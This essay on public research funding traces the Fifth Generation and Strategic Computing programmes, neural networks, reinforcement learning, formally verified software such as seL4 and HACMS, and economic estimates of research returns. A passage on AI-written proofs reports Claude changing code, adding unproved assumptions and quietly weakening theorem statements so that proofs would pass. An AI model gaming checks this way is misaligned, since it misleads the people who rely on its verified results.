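Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over about ten years it spent roughly ¥54 billion, or some $400 million, on computers that were meant to reason, translate and converse. It planned to express knowledge as logical statements and build machines with many processors to draw conclusions from them, at 100 million to a billion logical steps per second. The prototypes came close to the lower speed, but no machine could converse or translate as planned, and few companies wanted specialized hardware when ordinary computers were improving quickly. The ministry gave the software away in 1992. The lasting benefits were research on parallel programming and a group of engineers who had learned to do it.

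The project alarmed other governments and helped to prompt the Alvey programme in Britain and Strategic Computing in the United States. Strategic Computing was a DARPA programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, with about 60% for industry. It chose three demonstrations to interest the armed forces: an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a system to help the navy manage air battles.

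The programme accounted for $435 million of federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988, calculated from the National Research Council's figures with and without it. Total annual federal AI funding rose from $106 million to $274 million over those years. Funding for basic research roughly doubled, to $86 million, so the programme did not replace it, but basic research's share of the total fell from 42% to 31%.

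Contractors struggled to meet the main milestones because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. Companies had also started selling expensive computers designed to run LISP, but that market collapsed when general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others became fast enough to run it.

Speech recognition was the most useful product. DARPA had earlier spent $3 million a year, from 1971 to 1976, on systems to understand a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the work a failure, and the agency cancelled the next phase. When it returned to speech in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests first. DARPA and the federal standards agency then ran yearly evaluations on the same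 material, which attracted teams from AT&T, Cambridge University and France. Good methods spread within a year or so, though the tests may also have discouraged researchers from trying very different approaches.

One of those methods came from James and Janet Baker, graduate students on the 1970s project. Other teams gave their programs rules of grammar and facts about the speaker, while the Bakers calculated which words were likely to follow one another. They later worked at IBM and at a subsidiary of Exxon, founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and won a series of DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997, after 26 years of work funded by both public and private money, the company released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

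Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation relied heavily on hand-written rules and planned only a small role for learning from data, which eventually worked much better. Both programmes therefore steered most of their teams toward what turned out to be the wrong methods.

### Small grants for unpopular ideas

Psychologists as much as computer scientists revived neural networks in the 1980s. At the University of California, San Diego, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularize a way of training networks with several layers. The method compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. According to AAU, the association of leading American research universities, the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF all supported this work. By the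 late 1990s the networks were out of fashion again, because other methods did as well and were easier to analyse.

Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives money from governments and private donors. In 2004 CIFAR put him in charge of a programme on neural networks with a budget of only a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars a year. The money paid mainly for researchers to meet, and the programme's members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other leaders of the field. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a yearly contest to identify the objects in photographs. The network's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

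Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar history. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) use it as an example of what long-term funding achieves. They credit NSF programmes in robotics, AI and cognitive science with supporting Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with his former student Richard Sutton, but they don't give the size of the grants. They also date the work to the 1990s, but Barto and Sutton began it in the late 1970s on an Air Force-funded project, which means the NSF helped to sustain the research but did not start it.

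One of their central ideas is to learn from the difference between successive predictions. Suppose a program gives itself a 50% chance of winning a game, and after the next move it thinks the chance is 70%. The first estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it slightly without waiting for the game to end. In general, it updates the value *V* of a position *s* by

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)],

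where *s′* is the next position, *r* is any reward received on the way, *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and *α* sets the size of the correction. With *α* = 0.1, *γ* = 1 and no immediate reward, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

Sutton published the method in 1988 while working for GTE, a telephone company. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it in a program that taught itself to play backgammon nearly as well as the best people. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, nearly 40 years after the first Air Force project began. AlphaGo had learned to judge which moves were worth considering, so it could ignore most of the possibilities that had worried Lighthill. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train chatbots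 on human ratings, and to train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems.

These examples make small grants look better than they were, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Many other researchers held unpopular ideas for decades and were wrong. But a funder can afford many small grants. On the figures above, the AI part of Strategic Computing cost more in an average month than CIFAR's neural network programme cost in ten years.

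### Companies take over

Private firms already held most AI patents in the 1990s, led by IBM, Hitachi and Motorola. After 2012, companies also began to pay for much of the fundamental research. The contest result had a direct commercial use, since firms such as Google and Facebook had billions of photographs to sort. Neural networks also kept improving with more data and computing power, and the large internet companies had plenty of both. Within months, a better network could go into products with hundreds of millions of users, so the companies no longer had to wait decades for a return.

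Technology companies started by hiring people trained with public money. Google bought the small company that Hinton and his two students had formed, and Facebook hired LeCun to run a new laboratory. Nextgov reports that a Stanford team won a DARPA race for driverless vehicles in 2005, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page later recruited the team to start the company's self-driving car project. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to Taufer and colleagues.

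The largest models then became too expensive for universities to develop. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million developing GPT-4, released in 2023, or about a seventh of what the NSF now spends on all its AI research in a year.

### Would AI exist without public money?

Advocates of public research often make strong claims about its effects. The AAU, for example, states on its page that the discoveries of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart would not have been possible without federal support. In the best-known claim of this kind, Matthew Hersch, a historian at Harvard, told Nextgov that the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. Because AI needs computers, his claim applies to AI indirectly, but it is not evidence for the value of AI research grants.

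From the 1960s to the 1990s DARPA provided most of the support for AI research in the United States, and its funding built the three leading university groups. The National Research Council found that IBM and AT&T, which had helped to start the field, cut back their programmes once they saw that fundamental research might produce nothing to sell for more than ten years. IBM's internal report on AI came about two years before DARPA, then called ARPA, began its large programme, so public funding did not drive IBM away, at least at first.

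Companies also did important work. IBM continued with speech recognition after DARPA gave it up in 1976. LeCun developed his networks for reading images at Bell Laboratories, and AT&T used them to read cheques. In 2012, Hinton's students used chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. The National Academies write that almost all the success of computer vision is "rooted in" government-funded research, but this does not rule out important contributions from companies.

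Machine translation offers a partial test of what industry would have done if governments had never funded AI. When American agencies withdrew their funding in the 1960s, American companies did not replace it on any significant scale. Experts from IBM and another computer company, Bunker-Ramo, had told ALPAC that they would not advise their firms to start a translation service. Some of the work moved abroad, and in 1978 the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project. The United States lost years of progress in machine translation. The test is imperfect because ALPAC had told companies as well as agencies that the technology was hopeless.

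Without public funding, AI as a whole would probably have followed a similar course, but later and perhaps in other countries. Any estimate of the delay in years is a guess. It might have been short for neural networks, which needed cheap computing power and large datasets, because companies were producing both for other reasons. The supply of trained researchers would probably have been delayed longer because it depended on universities.

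## Verified software: public research on making computers reliable

Formal verification is the closest precedent for public research on trustworthy AI, because governments funded it specifically to make software reliable. They funded the internet and AI mainly to gain new abilities, with reliability as a secondary aim. Laboratories in Australia and France proved that two demanding pieces of software meet their specifications, and DARPA used one of them to protect a helicopter from hackers. Few companies adopted the method, because it was expensive and their customers did not ask for it. AI systems that write proofs are now removing much of the expense.

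In the United States, the NSF built up the wider academic field of trustworthy computing, which also includes security and privacy. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces the field's foundations to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 National Academies report. The NSF then started its Trusted Computing programme in 2001, 13 years after the Morris worm, and followed it with Cyber Trust in 2004, Trustworthy Computing in 2007 and a programme on secure and trustworthy systems in 2011.

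### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification needs a program, a specification of what the program should do, and a proof that connects them. Take a program that calculates the absolute value of a whole number *x*:

if *x* < 0, return −*x*; otherwise, return *x*.

A specification for the result *r* might be: *r* ≥ 0, and either *r* = *x* or *r* = −*x*.

The proof has two cases. If *x* < 0, the program returns −*x*, which is positive. If *x* ≥ 0, it returns *x*, which is not negative. Both results meet the specification, and the two cases cover every number, whereas a test covers only the numbers somebody tries. Proofs about real programs have many thousands of steps, so a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic.

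This proof assumes that the computer calculates −*x* exactly. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. It cannot store the negative of the lowest value, so negating the lowest value usually returns it unchanged. The program therefore gives a wrong answer for one input in 4.3 billion, which random tests would probably miss. A proof based on the machine's arithmetic would have exposed the problem.

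The specification can also be too weak. If it required only that *r* ≥ 0, a program that always returned 0 would pass. And no proof can show that the absolute value was the right thing to calculate.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. NICTA, a research laboratory with Australian government funding, completed the proof in 2009. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly language, as Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4*, and the proof has 200,000 lines.

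The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines sets out what the kernel should do when a program makes a request. A more detailed version adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, which in turn does only what the abstract specification allows. Anything proved about the abstract specification in the same logic is therefore true of the C code.

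Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must remain true after every operation. For example, a reference to an object must always point to an object of the right type. The team proved over 150 invariants, which together imply that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and that no malformed request can subvert it.

These guarantees assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct, and the proof left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the team later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. This removed the need to trust the compiler, according to the project's blog, microkerneldude.

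Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for another kernel would take 6 person-years. Adding one new feature to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of re-verification.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

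### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, so a faulty compiler can break a correct program. Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, wrote a C compiler called CompCert and proved it correct. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the code and proof together have 42,000 lines and took three person-years. It suggests that CompCert took less effort than seL4 partly because its specification is short: the compiled program must behave as the original allows. A compiler also works in separate stages, and Leroy could prove each one separately.

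Other researchers later tested CompCert and other C compilers on random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. By 2011 they had found 325 bugs across the compilers. CompCert's bugs were all in parts that the proof did not cover or had assumed to be correct. Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no errors in the translation stages that Leroy had verified, while every other compiler had some. This is stronger evidence for verification than seL4's list of defects, because outsiders ran the same test on verified and unverified compilers.

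### A helicopter and a team of hackers

seL4 and CompCert helped to persuade DARPA to start its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, known as HACMS. Australian and French public money thus produced a spillover for the American armed forces. Fisher and colleagues, who include managers of the programme, describe how it tried to protect vehicles from remote attack. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

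DARPA first gave professional hackers, called the red team, six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and all their documents and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, crash its operator's computer and take over the controls.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, using a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks to attack the quadcopter, again with full access to the source code, and could not break in. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on hardware.

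Rewriting all the software on a military helicopter would be impractical, so in the next phase the researchers protected the essential parts from the rest. They gave the quadcopter one computer for flying and another for communicating with the ground, as on the Little Bird. They used seL4 to divide the communications computer into two partitions. One contained the verified security code, and the other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera application. Boeing set up the Little Bird similarly. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

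This time the red team could also start from inside, with full administrator control of the Linux partition. In six weeks they could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from within during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally. The safety pilot on the Little Bird noticed no change in handling.

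In the last phase, the researchers added a verified "geofence", which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. It kept the Little Bird inside its area even when a maintenance worker had loaded malicious software or a camera had arrived with it preinstalled.

According to its final report, published by the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017), the red team was there to keep the researchers focused on realistic attacks. Its early success against every vehicle makes its later failures stronger evidence that security had improved. Six weeks of attacks cannot establish a DARPA testing expert's claim that the quadcopter was probably the most secure drone in the world. The tests also do not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers had added credentials and redesigned the software as well.

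### Why few buyers followed

DARPA reports that the HACMS tools have passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. But full verification remained rare. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000. Verified products also reached the market later, usually had fewer features, and often ran somewhat slower. seL4 was nearly as fast as its rivals, but only because its team had put extra effort into the most important operation.

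Even with enough experts, somebody has to write the specification. This is fairly easy for a compiler, but a microkernel has no concise definition of correct behaviour, and most commercial software is less well defined than a microkernel. Developers also change commercial software constantly, and each change may require new proofs.

Companies did adopt methods that take less work but prove less. Facebook's Infer tool checks each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, but rules out only a few kinds of error. At Amazon, an engineer presented a method for checking designs to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", because its usual name might have put them off trying it.

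Software companies have rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, so they have had little reason to buy stronger guarantees. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, and that contractors would then acquire the skills and use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. DARPA's HACMS programme showed that suppliers could produce secure software, but it could not create enough customers for it. Congress later told the Defense Department to study these methods but did not require them in contracts.

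### Extending proof to learned models

Wing argues that researchers should extend this tradition to AI. In the usual notation, *M* ⊨ *P* means that a program *M* has a property *P*, such as never crashing. When the program's environment matters, researchers add a description of it, *E*, and prove *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*. For a self-driving car, *E* would describe roads, traffic and pedestrians.

For a model trained on data, Wing proposes *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, which means that the model *M* satisfies the property *P* on the data described by *D*. This is the data the model will receive in use, including data that was not in its training set. Both the model and the property may involve probabilities, so the proof methods must handle those as well as ordinary logic.

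Robustness is one property that researchers can write down. Suppose *f*(*x*) is the label a model gives to a picture *x*. They can try to prove that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* that alters each pixel by at most *ε*.

With a small *ε*, this covers faint noise, but not graffiti on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a lot and has fooled real classifiers. Wing would like proofs that cover meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening a picture. Which changes matter depends on the task. A dent in a door shouldn't affect the output of a model that detects cars on the road, but it should affect the output of one that inspects cars in a factory.

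The greater difficulty is that a learned model has no short specification. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train models on examples. The data is also hard to describe. A model is only meant to work in certain conditions, so a proof should not have to cover every possible set of data, but a description of those conditions may repeat the mistaken assumptions that went into the model. Wing suggests checking the description separately with statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for people to inspect. These are still research proposals, and Wing accepts that properties such as transparency may never have a formal definition.

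HACMS suggests another approach, which is to leave the model unverified and prove something about the software around it. The researchers showed that the camera application could not interfere with the flight, but not that the application itself worked. Britain's ARIA has pursued a related idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. The approach works best when the harm is easy to define, such as leaving a set area. It would do little to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

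### AI that writes the proofs

AI has recently become very good at writing proofs that computers can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published such a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs. Nobody could read the whole proof, but a small program can confirm every step, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software.

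Proofs about software also take much less time to produce than they used to. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), Paraskevopoulou describes using Claude to verify one stage of a compiler called CertiCoq. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months to verify a closely related stage, although Claude used their proof as a template.

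Earlier AI systems had typically proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that Claude proved all 4,257 theorems it was given from the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. Claude also proved 217 theorems about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. People had already stated and proved all of these theorems, and Claude may have seen some of the published proofs in training, so new software would be a better test.

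In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching that was not designed for verification. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it is harder than writing the code and proof together. The table compares the result with the original seL4 proof.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
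|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort, including new tools | about 20 person-years | two researchers over 102 days |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Compiler and start-up code | assumed correct | covered |
| Every request finishes | proved | not proved |

Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, which is less than a thirtieth of the seL4 team's effort. The comparison is rough, because the theorems differ and the xv6 researchers could build on later tools such as Iris. They paid under $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, including some that could crash the kernel. When they changed the code, Claude typically took 35 minutes to update the proofs, although most of these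 updates were mechanical.

Claude sometimes cheated when writing proofs. When it could not prove that one part of xv6 was correct, it changed the code in one attempt and added an unproved assumption in another. The proof was failing because of a bug that Claude had missed. Paraskevopoulou also caught it quietly weakening a statement to make it easier to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes the same tendency and concludes that human experts must take charge of the specification.

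A proof checker can't detect that a specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoding program passed the proof checker even though it worked for only one of its possible settings. The xv6 researchers found late in their project that their theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. Claude had noted the problem in a long design document that they had not read in full.

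AI has not reduced how much people must read to know what a proof means. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about as many as seL4's abstract specification, and on another 21,212 lines describing the processor. The researchers also found a bug in the processor description.

Companies are now investing in this technology, partly because AI can also find and exploit software flaws quickly. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups are building systems to verify software, but that someone must still specify how each program should behave. Public funders therefore have less reason to pay for routine proofs, and more reason to pay for specifications, hardware descriptions and tools that many companies can share. Iris, one such tool, came from a Max Planck institute in Germany and Aarhus University in Denmark. Industry can provide some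 of this itself. For example, RISC-V International, an industry association, adopted the processor description that the xv6 researchers used. For learned models, the missing specification remains a research problem, even if proofs become easier to produce.

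## What studies find about the returns to public research

Writers tell the histories of the internet, modern AI and verified software because public research paid off in those cases. Economists have tried to measure the average return on public research. Their best estimates for the United States put the benefits of non-defence research at several times its cost. The estimates for defence research are much less certain.

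### Why famous successes cannot show an average return

Suppose a government funds 100 projects at $1 million each. Two of them produce $40 million each, and the other 98 produce nothing. A history of the two successes would show a return of $40 per dollar, but the whole program returned 80 cents per dollar. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that few people write case studies of failures, even though research often fails.

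Counting every grant would solve this problem but leave another, because funders try to back promising fields. If a field gets more money just as it is about to make progress, the progress will come after the money even if the money didn't cause it. Economists therefore look for cases in which some researchers got more money than others by accident, or for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Medical grants near the cut-off

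The funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, create such accidents. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good. If a research area has ten applications near the cut-off, about five should get money, but sometimes seven do, and the area receives a windfall.

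Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these windfalls to measure how NIH funding affects drug and biotechnology companies. They looked at applications within 25 places of the cut-off. Among funded grants in that range, a better rank did not predict more papers or patents, which supports the assumption that luck determined which applications were funded. They then traced grants to the papers they funded, and those papers to the company patents that cite them.

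Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.3 more company patents citing NIH-funded work. When they also counted company patents on related subjects that did not cite NIH-funded work, the increase was 2.7. This wider total would not have risen if public money had simply replaced the companies' own research. More than half of the patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's own area, which fits Nelson's point that basic research has uses nobody planned for.

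The figure of 2.7 is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. Simpler comparisons that do not rely on windfalls give more precise figures of 3.2 to 3.6, but the NIH's skill in choosing fields could explain part of those figures.

Estimating the dollar value of these patents takes more assumptions. The extra $10 million in NIH funding produced about 0.054 patents on approved drugs. An approved drug has about eight patents, so this is roughly 0.007 of a drug. An average drug earned $3.47 billion in lifetime sales, which makes the funding's share $23.4 million, or $2.34 in sales per dollar. Sales are a poor measure of benefit because they don't account for the high costs of developing and making a drug, and patients may value it at far more than its price. Azoulay and colleagues therefore declined to calculate a rate of return.

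### Budget decisions and national productivity

Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a study of one agency cannot show whether its results are typical. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to estimate the return for the country as a whole. They collected the research budgets that Congress had approved since 1947 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the NSF, which together account for about 90% of federal research spending.

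They found 257 large changes and read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as the NIH's extra money in the 2009 stimulus. The others had longer-term aims, such as reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They then followed business productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, for 15 years after each change.

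After an increase in non-defence research, productivity did not change for several years and then slowly rose. An increase large enough to add 1% to the government's research capital (the accumulated value of its past research) raised productivity by about 0.2% after 15 years. Valuable patents and new science PhDs increased before productivity did, as one would expect if the research caused the rise in productivity.

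Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that one more dollar of research capital adds about $1.71 a year to national output. Research loses about 16% of its value each year as it goes out of date, so the government must keep spending to maintain that dollar. With future amounts discounted at 7% a year, the benefit per dollar spent is

1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43.

Their other estimates range from about $6 to $9. *The Returns to Government R&D* now estimates yearly returns of 140% to 210%, a narrower range than the 150% to 300% in an earlier version.

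These figures depend heavily on data from the space race. Excluding the NASA budgets hardly changes the central estimate but widens the 95% range for the yearly return from 107–222% to 62–401%. Excluding the years around 1960 leaves the result only marginally significant. The estimates are also averages over more than 70 years, and the return on additional funding may be lower.

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defence research had a positive effect on productivity. This complicates using the ARPANET as a typical example of public research, since ARPA was a defence agency. But most new defence research money goes to developing equipment, and much of the work is secret, whereas ARPA's computing office paid for open research at universities. The study also tracks effects for only 15 years, about half the time the internet took to become a commercial service.

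Other recent studies also find high returns to non-defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite two from 2025: the Congressional Budget Office calculated a return of $7.60 per dollar, and Gazzani and colleagues used patents to estimate about $8. The agreement is encouraging, but all three estimates, including Fieldhouse and Mertens's own, draw on the same American history since the Second World War. For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2025 comparison of OECD countries by Moretti and colleagues that did find benefits for private research and productivity.

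### Wartime contracts

The Second World War provides a test of very large-scale applied research. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed 2,254 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, for work on radar, penicillin, the early stages of the atomic bomb and much else. At the peak, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

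*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares places and technologies that received a lot of funding from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War with others that received little or none. The office chose projects to win the war, with little regard for their commercial future, which makes the comparison fairer. Patenting also followed similar trends in both groups before 1940. By 1970, the most heavily funded combinations of county and technology were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where MIT developed radar, became a centre of the electronics industry.

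Most of the later patents did not come from the wartime contractors or build directly on their inventions. New firms started in these places and others moved in. Gross and Sampat conclude that the growth benefited from later federal money but did not depend on it. A managed programme can therefore have lasting effects even when its goals are short-term and practical.

The study measures gaps between places, not the national return. If an engineer moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two states grew by more than the country gained. Gross and Sampat found that American patenting in the funded technologies pulled ahead of patenting abroad, so relocation within the country is unlikely to explain the whole result. But a wartime government could recruit the country's best scientists almost at will, which no AI programme can do.

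### Where the five-dollar figure comes from

Advocates of research funding often say that each dollar returns five. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, does so in its *Fact of the Week* (2021). The figure comes from Jones and Summers, who asked what would happen if a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it had left off. They did not study individual programmes.

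The country would save one year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of income a year late. If *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, *r* the discount rate, and *x*/*y* the share of national income spent on research, the ratio of benefits to costs is

(*g*/*r*) ÷ (*x*/*y*).

For the United States, *g* is about 1.8% and *x*/*y* about 2.7%. With a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027, or 13.3. This method counts failed projects as well as successful ones, and it includes spillovers between firms without having to trace them. Jones and Summers then tested how much the answer depends on their assumptions, changing one at a time:

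| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive 20 years later | $4.9 |
| Costs include firms' new equipment and buildings | $5.3 |
| Costs include all investment that raises capital per person | $4.0 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |

They chose about $5 as a conservative summary and thought $10 or even $20 possible.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that growth would stop without this spending. Some improvements cost almost nothing because they come from workers finding better ways to do their jobs. If these account for half of all growth, the lowest figure in the table falls from $4 to $2. That is still a good return, but the calculation assumes a link between research and growth that the studies of NIH grants and federal budgets try to test.

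The calculation also combines public and private research, and 63% of American research and development spending goes to product development. Clancy explains that the calculation cannot show whether government research does better or worse than the average. ITIF (2020) nevertheless presented an earlier version of it as a return on government investment. The $7.43 from Fieldhouse and Mertens is a better figure to cite for public research, as long as the writer notes that it excludes defence.

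### The sceptics

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that science does well without the state. Britain led the Industrial Revolution with little public money for science, while France spent more and fell behind. The United States became the world's richest large economy before its government funded much research. Gross and Sampat confirm that federal research was very small before 1940, except in agriculture, and that foundations and companies paid for most academic science. According to Kealey, American growth did not speed up after the government took over research funding. He also thinks Arrow exaggerated how easily firms can copy each other, because a firm needs good scientists of its own to understand its rivals' findings.

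The last point is a good one, and it helps explain why AI companies publish research and hire academics. The history is less persuasive. Britain and France differed in many ways, and the United States before 1940 could draw on European science that it had not paid for. Public research could also have contributed a lot to the steady growth after 1945 if new ideas were becoming harder to find. Kealey shows that a country can grow rich without much public research, but the budget study is better evidence on whether more public research would make it richer.

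The American economist Austan Goolsbee argued in a 1998 paper, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, that increases in government research spending partly go to higher pay for existing scientists. This happens because most research money pays salaries and it takes years to train new scientists. Suppose an agency raises its budget by 10% and pay rises by 4%. The agency gets only 5.8% more research (1.10 ÷ 1.04), and companies must also pay their own scientists more. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this effect might make the usual figures for what research policy achieves 30% to 50% too high.

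That correction applies to studies that treat a 10% larger budget as 10% more research, but not to Fieldhouse and Mertens. They compare dollars spent with the productivity that followed, so any money lost to higher pay has already lowered their estimate. They also found that the number of researchers grew for three to eight years after a budget increase, and that new science PhDs peaked after about ten years. Because the supply of scientists responds slowly, Goolsbee's warning matters most for a sudden funding increase in a field with few trained people, such as AI safety.

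Public money can also crowd out private money directly, by paying for research that a company would have done anyway. In a 2000 study of US grants to small technology firms, Scott Wallsten found that the firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for every dollar they received. In the same year, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole surveyed the literature and found signs of such substitution in about a third of the studies.

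CSIS states that public and private AI research support each other, but cites no study. The evidence on research in general mildly supports this claim. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research capital rose by up to 20 cents for each extra dollar of federal non-defence research capital. After increases in defence research capital, it rose by up to 85 cents per dollar and later fell by about as much. The NIH study found no net loss of company patents. The firms Wallsten studied received money for products they hoped to sell, whereas most NIH grants pay for work that no company would fund alone. Crowding out is therefore a reason not to spend public money on research with an obvious buyer, such as work to stop chatbots from inventing company policies.

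### The government as customer

Kealey's argument looks stronger for the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959 with their companies' money. At the time, the armed forces were funding research on other ways to make electronics smaller.

The government's main contribution was to buy integrated circuits. Nextgov describes the government as the dominant early customer, whose orders led manufacturers to make the circuits cheaper and more reliable. In his 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, John Tilton reported that the government bought all American output in 1962, when a circuit cost $50 on average. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37%. Missile and spacecraft builders needed small, light, reliable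 parts and were willing to pay high prices for them before other customers were.

Nobody can say how much of the fall in price these orders caused, since companies would have found other customers eventually. But buying circuits had an advantage over funding research, because officials only had to specify what the circuits must do and test whether they did it, without guessing which technical approach would win. By contrast, DARPA's helicopter programme had a technology that worked but few customers. Studies of research budgets largely miss the effect of purchases like the circuit orders, because they do not count as research.

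### How the GPS total adds up

Very large estimates of the benefits from a single technology need careful interpretation. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International for NIST estimated that GPS had produced $1.4 trillion in benefits for the American private sector since the 1980s. According to Nextgov, about 90% of this came after 2010.

A study of the economic benefits of GPS takes one industry at a time. The analysts ask what firms would have used without GPS, estimate how much more that would have cost each user, and multiply by the number of users. If 10,000 surveying teams would each spend $20,000 more a year with older instruments, the benefit is $200 million a year. The analysts then add up the benefits across years and industries.

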